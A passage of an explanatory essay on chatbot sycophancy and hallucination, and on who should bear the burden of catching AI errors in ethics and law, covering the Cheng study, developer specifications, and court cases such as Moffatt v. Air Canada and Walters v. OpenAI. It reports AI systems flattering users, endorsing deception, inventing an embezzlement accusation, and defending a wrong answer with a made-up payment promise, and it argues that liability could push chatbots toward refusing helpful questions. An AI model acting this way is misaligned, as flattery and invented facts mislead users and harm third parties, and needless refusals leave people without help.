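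A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues helps explain why developers may be slow to remove sycophancy. The 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. A sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. Yet they rated its responses as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

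A developer that trains its model on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it. Some of the harm also falls on people who never rate the chatbot. The woman who quarrelled with her sister may be pleased with a reply that takes her side, but that reply may also make her less likely to call her sister.

Changing the chatbot's tone may not be enough. When Cheng and colleagues made sycophantic replies more neutral in tone but kept their content the same, the effects were similar. A chatbot that avoids exclamation marks, expressions of sympathy and the word "I" can still tell people they did nothing wrong. But Gao and colleagues cite research in which more human-like language increased people's trust and reliance, so a plainer style could make users less ready to accept a false statement.

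Training a model to disagree doesn't solve the problem either. In the number experiment by Batista and Griffiths, an agent that contradicted people's guesses lowered their confidence without reliably helping them find the rule. A useful reply to the woman would depend on what happened between her and her sister, and might mention what the sister could say in her own defence.

### What developers say they want

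The table compares how OpenAI and Anthropic say their models should behave, based on OpenAI's Model Spec as of late 2025 and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The assistant should help users, not flatter them or always agree with them. | Claude should not be sycophantic, and should not tell even white lies. |
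| Uncertainty | A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. | Claude should express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and admit when it doesn't know. |
| Reliance | The assistant should support users' connections with other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. | Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support while helping the user find other sources of it. |

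The documents agree on flattery but differ more on uncertainty and reliance. OpenAI's ranking places declining to answer above giving a wrong answer, whereas the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise score the two equally. But the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should decline, because a hedged guess may turn out right or wrong. That decision depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

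Anthropic's test for reliance allows for the good reasons people often have to delegate. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, while a student who wants to become a programmer might regret copying it. But a model has to infer which kind of user it is dealing with, often from one short message. The test also works better for habits than for single answers, since nobody would endorse relying on an answer they knew was wrong.

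These documents state aims that a model may not meet. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025. That April, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

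The problem persisted in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. In that number experiment, the model's ordinary behaviour raised people's confidence in guesses that were mostly wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, but all were older than Anthropic's 2026 constitution, so the results can't show whether it has made Claude less sycophantic. To find out, outside researchers would have to run the same test on successive models and include cases in which the user is right, because otherwise a model could score well by disagreeing with everyone.

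### What these changes cost

Companies have reason to worry that friction will drive users away. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One required prompts of at least 20 words, another replied only with questions, and a third showed its answer only while the user held down four keys. All six increased people's workload and the time they took, although people also felt more ownership of what they wrote. Chen and Gero had already rejected longer waiting times, which they thought might feel like a punishment.

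Participants in this study couldn't easily switch to a competitor, so it doesn't show how many people would. It also didn't measure whether friction helped them reject wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, people can easily open another chatbot, so a company that adds friction when its competitors don't may lose users. It could limit the loss by adding friction only where mistakes are serious. For example, a chatbot might ask users to double-check a medicine dose but not a recipe. A rule that applied to all companies would reduce the competitive disadvantage.

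Hedging has a similar problem, because a hedge on every answer works like a disclaimer. Biswas and Lin found wording that expressed uncertainty in 62% of the answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Across all the chatbots they studied, such wording was associated with only a 10% increase in the odds that a user would ask for evidence or confirmation instead of accepting the answer. The data don't establish whether the hedges caused this difference, and some users may have checked answers outside the conversation, which the data don't cover. A hedge is more useful if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong and names the doubtful part, such as the date in an otherwise reliable summary.

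Making a model more accurate avoids both problems, but people may check a more accurate model less. Suppose a developer halves a model's error rate and users stop checking its answers completely. Half as many errors remain, and all of them go uncaught. This is worse than before only if users used to catch more than half of the errors. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments caught far fewer than that. If most users are like them, halving the error rate would leave fewer uncaught errors even if nobody checked again.

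However, the remaining errors might do more harm. People may trust a more accurate chatbot with their tax return instead of their holiday plans, and its errors may be harder to notice. Professionals who check carefully also have more to lose if they relax. If a lawyer who used to catch 95% of false citations stops checking because the error rate has halved, her filings will contain ten times as many.

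## Who should bear the burden, in ethics and in law

Better products make fewer errors, but some remain. Someone has to do the work of catching them, and someone has to bear the loss when an error isn't caught, but these can be different people. For example, banks ask customers to watch for card fraud but usually refund them when a thief uses their card. A company that posts a notice telling users to double-check answers is giving them the work of catching errors. If it cites that notice in court, it is arguing that they should bear the loss as well.

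### Duties that people can't meet

Many philosophers hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If people can't reliably notice an AI system's errors, it seems wrong to blame them for missing one, and the job of catching errors should pass to someone who can do it.

But the experiments show that noticing errors is hard, though possible. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about a fifth of the assistant's wrong answers in the first experiment, and about two-fifths when they later received money and feedback. The political philosopher David Estlund argued in 2011 that people can have a duty to do something even if they are very unlikely to do it. Someone who finds it hard to be honest on his tax return still ought to be honest. Professionals also accept harder duties than checking a chatbot's answer. An anaesthetist has to watch a patient's monitors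 for hours when nothing happens, and courts sanction lawyers who file invented citations even if the citations looked convincing.

This reply is more persuasive about one answer than about a thousand. A user who can check any single answer will still miss some errors if she has to check them all, just as a typist who could have avoided any particular typo can't avoid every typo for a year. Professions that depend on sustained attention plan for such lapses. Air traffic controllers take regular breaks, and surgical teams count their swabs before they close a wound. Most chatbot users have no such support.

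Whether users ought to check an AI system's output is a separate question from whether a developer may rely on them to do it. In a 1986 paper, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book and could do it on time, but would keep putting it off if he agreed. They concluded that he ought to decline. Whether or not they are right about him, an editor who knows his habits and needs the review should ask someone else. Likewise, a developer who knows that most users won't check the output is at fault for relying on them, even if the users may also be at fault for not checking.

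### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

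For many faults, the developer should bear the burden, because it can fix the fault once for everyone. If 1% of answers are wrong and each uncaught error wastes 100 minutes, halving the error rate saves an average of half a minute per answer. If the work takes engineers 10,000 hours, or 600,000 minutes, the time saved equals the time spent after 1.2 million answers. Users who check for errors themselves have to spend four minutes on every answer.

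Sometimes the business that puts a chatbot on its website can fix a failure most easily. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, sued a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had told a visitor that its two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had a specialist qualification. After the association complained, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that blocked the word in the chatbot's replies. Without these changes, prospective patients would have had to check the directors' qualifications themselves.

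However, only the user knows what is at stake. A question about grapefruit and a heart medicine may come from a pharmacology student or from someone about to take the pill. The developer, in turn, knows more about how likely an answer is to be wrong. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to ask who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. With a general-purpose chatbot, neither the developer nor the user can do that alone. It would make sense for the developer to reduce errors and show users where they are likely, and for users to decide which answers matter enough to check. But users can't make that decision well if they know only the stakes, so knowing the stakes is a poor reason to leave everything to them.

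Making developers pay for every loss could also make users careless. Courts often respond by reducing compensation when the person who suffered the loss was careless too. A traveller who believed a chatbot about a visa and ignored an email from her airline saying the opposite might recover only part of the price of her holiday. But this gives users no reason to take care on behalf of others, such as the Munich publishers, who could not have checked answers that appeared on strangers' screens.

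Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, want companies to be liable for their AI systems' errors because that would push them to make the systems more accurate. They point out that a company would be responsible for inaccurate summaries by human writers, and warn that excusing AI errors would reward businesses for replacing people with unreliable software. They also calculate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. This estimate assumes every search produces an AI Overview, so the real number must be lower.

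Schneier and Sanders accept that liability might make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. But this would remove right answers along with wrong ones. A developer that pays for all the harm its chatbot does, but earns only a few dollars a month from a user it helps, has a reason to refuse questions even when answering would do more good than harm. Such refusals may most hurt people who can't afford a human lawyer.

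### Design before warnings

Under ISO 12100, an international standard for the safety of machinery, designers should first remove hazards through the design itself, then add guards against those that remain, and only then inform users about any remaining risk. The maker of a meat slicer can't leave the blade exposed and rely on a warning sticker, because a guard still works when the operator is tired or has never read the manual.

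American product liability law takes a similar approach. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow, treats a product as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is unreasonably dangerous without it. Its commentary says that warnings are generally no substitute for a reasonably safe design, because users may not see them, pay attention or be motivated enough to follow them. The previous Restatement (1965) allowed sellers to assume that people would read and heed a warning. The experiments on AI disclaimers support the newer view.

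By this reasoning, a company should first train its model to flatter users less and make up fewer facts, then add safeguards such as a tool that looks up each citation, and use notices only for the remaining errors. The chatbot reminder laws in several American states start with notices instead.

Unlike a slicer, though, a chatbot has no fixed use to design for. Pichai said that AI tools are helpful "if you want to creatively write something", according to the BBC's *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*. A novelist may want a chatbot to invent a court case, while a lawyer needs it not to. A claimant would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose language model that never hallucinates.

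Developers can still foresee many uses of a chatbot. Designers who follow ISO 12100 must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and chatbot companies know that people ask about medicines and legal disputes. A kitchen knife also has many uses and must be sharp to be useful, but its maker can still attach the handle securely. Few people have any use for an invented citation in a real legal brief or for false praise of a bad plan, so developers can work on these faults without deciding what a chatbot is for. The lack of a fixed use matters more when developers decide how many errors are acceptable, because an error rate that is harmless in dinner suggestions may be dangerous in answers about doses.

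American courts have not decided whether a chatbot is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's companion app as one for claims about its design, but the parties later settled. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble says that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would help someone who took a dangerous dose but not someone who lost the price of an air fare or whose reputation was damaged.

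### The checker who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

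In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but never identified her as a pedestrian. American accident investigators said the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with watching a system that usually works. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was far from blameless, but Uber had given her a task that decades of research suggested people do badly.

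Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are largely unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to use. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

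Removing the checker could still make things worse. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 100 families a month, and a caseworker catches 30 of the mistakes, so those families get their money. But if staff working without the software would have wrongly refused only 60 families, adopting it has raised wrongful refusals from 60 to 70 a month, even with her checks. The agency should keep her for as long as it uses the software, but it should not have adopted the software on the grounds that she would catch its mistakes.

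An organisation can also keep a human checker without making her take all the blame. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A hospital could similarly ask doctors to review an AI system's recommendations and investigate the whole process when they miss an error.

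### Learning to live with the technology

Some people would rather let users adapt, as they adapted to earlier technologies. Internet users learned that a message that appears to be from their bank may come from a thief, and that anyone can edit Wikipedia. If developers had to remove every known fault from a new tool before releasing it, people would wait years for its benefits. Pichai told the BBC that Google was moving fast because he thought consumers were demanding it.

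Protecting users also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit, although later research has mostly found a smaller effect. A chatbot that withholds every uncertain answer may similarly leave people with no practice in judging answers. It also overrides the wishes of an adult who accepts the risk and would rather have an imperfect answer about his medication than none.

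The history of the car supports only part of this argument. In the early 1920s, more than 20 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, compared with fewer than two today. Drivers adapted, and states began to license them, but manufacturers also made cars safer by adding seat belts and collapsible steering columns, and engineers built safer roads.

To adapt, people also need a fairly stable technology and some feedback, and chatbot users often have neither. Someone who learned in 2023 to look for invented references may now miss the overstated summaries that Illingworth describes as the usual fault. Leaving faults in a product also doesn't necessarily keep its users skilled. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and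 in 22.4% of those they later performed without it. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. But if using an AI system does erode skill, people will become worse at catching its errors as they come to depend on it more.

It seems reasonable to let people learn from mistakes that are small, soon obvious and their own, such as a sauce that separates in the freezer. A wrong dose of medicine may be none of these, and when an AI system's answer to one person contains a false accusation against another, the accused person has made no mistake to learn from.

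### The airline and the radio host

Two North American decisions point in different directions on whether users should check what AI systems tell them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims tribunal considered the case of Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website said he couldn't, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

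Moffatt's claim amounted to negligent misrepresentation. According to Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, told him something untrue or misleading, and acted negligently, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found for him on every point and awarded him the difference in fares. It also rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

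Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Unlike the lost diner in Boyd's example, Moffatt could have checked with one click, because the chatbot's answer linked to the page, but the tribunal still didn't expect him to.

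The decision settles less about AI disclaimers than people often assume. Sookman notes that Air Canada doesn't seem to have relied on a disclaimer in its website terms, and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline referred to terms in its tariff but never produced the contract, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*. Sookman also cites a report that Air Canada had not used AI to build the chatbot. Another company could therefore defend itself with a prominent warning, or with evidence that it had tested its chatbot carefully.

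*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl had seen disclaimers about incorrect information. He doubted the answer, established within about 90 minutes that it was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

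Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Goldman describes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings, would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact without trying to verify it. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters could not recover damages, since he had conceded that he suffered no actual harm.

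Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. This is the legal version of the complaint about predictable failures, and the judge rejected it. She said that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistake however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. OpenAI's expert said the company's efforts to prevent and warn about errors led the industry, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. The warnings therefore helped OpenAI both by affecting what a reader would believe and by counting as precautions.

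The two decisions are compatible because the cases were so different. Moffatt was the user, believed the answer and lost money. Walters was the subject of an answer, and Riehl, its only known reader, soon discovered that it was false. Riehl did what the notices ask of users, so the case doesn't show who should pay when a user believes ChatGPT and acts on the answer. The statements also differed, since Air Canada can easily find out its own refund rules, while OpenAI can't know every fact that a user might ask about.

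Commentators disagree about how much weight the Georgia disclaimers will carry. Commentary from AEI, an American think tank, notes that the outcome encourages companies to disclose their products' problems, and quotes OpenAI's terms, which tell users that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy". Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing one. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the court's assumption to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. On that view, a company that persuades the public to rely on its chatbot weakens its defence that no reasonable person would have believed its output.

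### Rulings from Germany and China

The Munich court considered a more typical reader than Riehl. In LG München I (2026), it accepted Google's point that users might know they had to check the links. But the chance to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and check every link.

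Google says its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). But the court found that the linked pages did not connect the publishers with the dubious companies that the overviews mentioned. The publishers therefore could not sue those websites over the connection, and if Google weren't responsible either, nobody would be.

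The ruling leaves open whether a disclaimer would have made a difference. The overview itself carried no warning, and further information appeared only if a reader clicked a menu. Google could now point to its notice telling readers to double-check, though it would still have to answer the court's comparison with headlines. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced a similar overview. The court said that even if Google's duty to check began only with a complaint, Google had failed to meet it.

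The cosmetic clinic also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes, and that patients would read the directors' accurate profiles anyway. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled against it in full, finding that the chatbot was a technical tool under the clinic's control. The ruling was not final as of June because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Vetrugno sees these cases, and two from 2025 in Frankfurt and Hamburg, as converging on holding companies responsible for what their AI systems generate, although the courts relied on different laws.

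A Chinese court took a view closer to Georgia's. In June 2025, a user asked an AI app about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The app's replies defended the address and included a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and an invitation to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. The user sued and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court held the developer had taken reasonable care, partly because it used common technical measures to improve accuracy and reminded users that answers might be wrong. Neither side appealed the decision, which CTILS dates to December 2025 and Liang to January 2026.

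| Case | Who sued | Basis of the claim | Role of warnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt (Canada) | The user | Negligent misrepresentation | Air Canada apparently cited none | User won |
| Walters (Georgia) | The subject of the answer | Defamation | Helped the developer | Developer won |
| Munich | The subjects of the answer | Harm to a company's reputation | None in the overview itself | Injunction against Google |
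| Hamm | A consumer association | Misleading commercial practice | Clinic said the public knows AI makes mistakes | Injunction against the clinic |
| Hangzhou | The user | Negligence | Helped the developer | Developer won |

The disagreement is partly due to what each claimant wanted. The German claimants mainly asked the courts to stop the false statements, and German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order. Walters and the Hangzhou user wanted money and had to show that the developer had been careless, so the developer's warnings counted in its favour. A company might therefore have to correct an answer without compensating anyone for it. The five cases are too few, and their facts too different, to show how courts will treat a user who saw a clear warning, believed the answer anyway and suffered serious harm.

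### What the EU's AI Act expects

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much.

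Awareness alone may not achieve much, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after these errors were explained to them. But Article 14 also makes the developer responsible for an interface that supports oversight. A developer might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, or by building something like the traffic light that helped the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The article doesn't specify which is required, so much will depend on the technical standards that interpret it. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This partly addresses Elish's concern about checkers who are blamed but have no control.

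When a system identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In Skitka's simulator, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors. Those pairs worked side by side, however, and two people who check separately can't simply defer to each other, though both may still defer to the system.

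These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Even then, they won't cover a traveller who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a visa, because that use isn't high-risk under the Act.

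Article 4 applies to AI systems of every kind, but its literacy requirement covers only the people who operate them. From February 2025, it required companies that develop or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate them on the companies' behalf, had sufficient AI literacy. In its original Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training, while keeping the training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems. Under either wording, a pharmacy that uses a chatbot has a reason to teach its employees how the chatbot fails, but no duty under Article 4 to teach the customers who ask it about their medicines.
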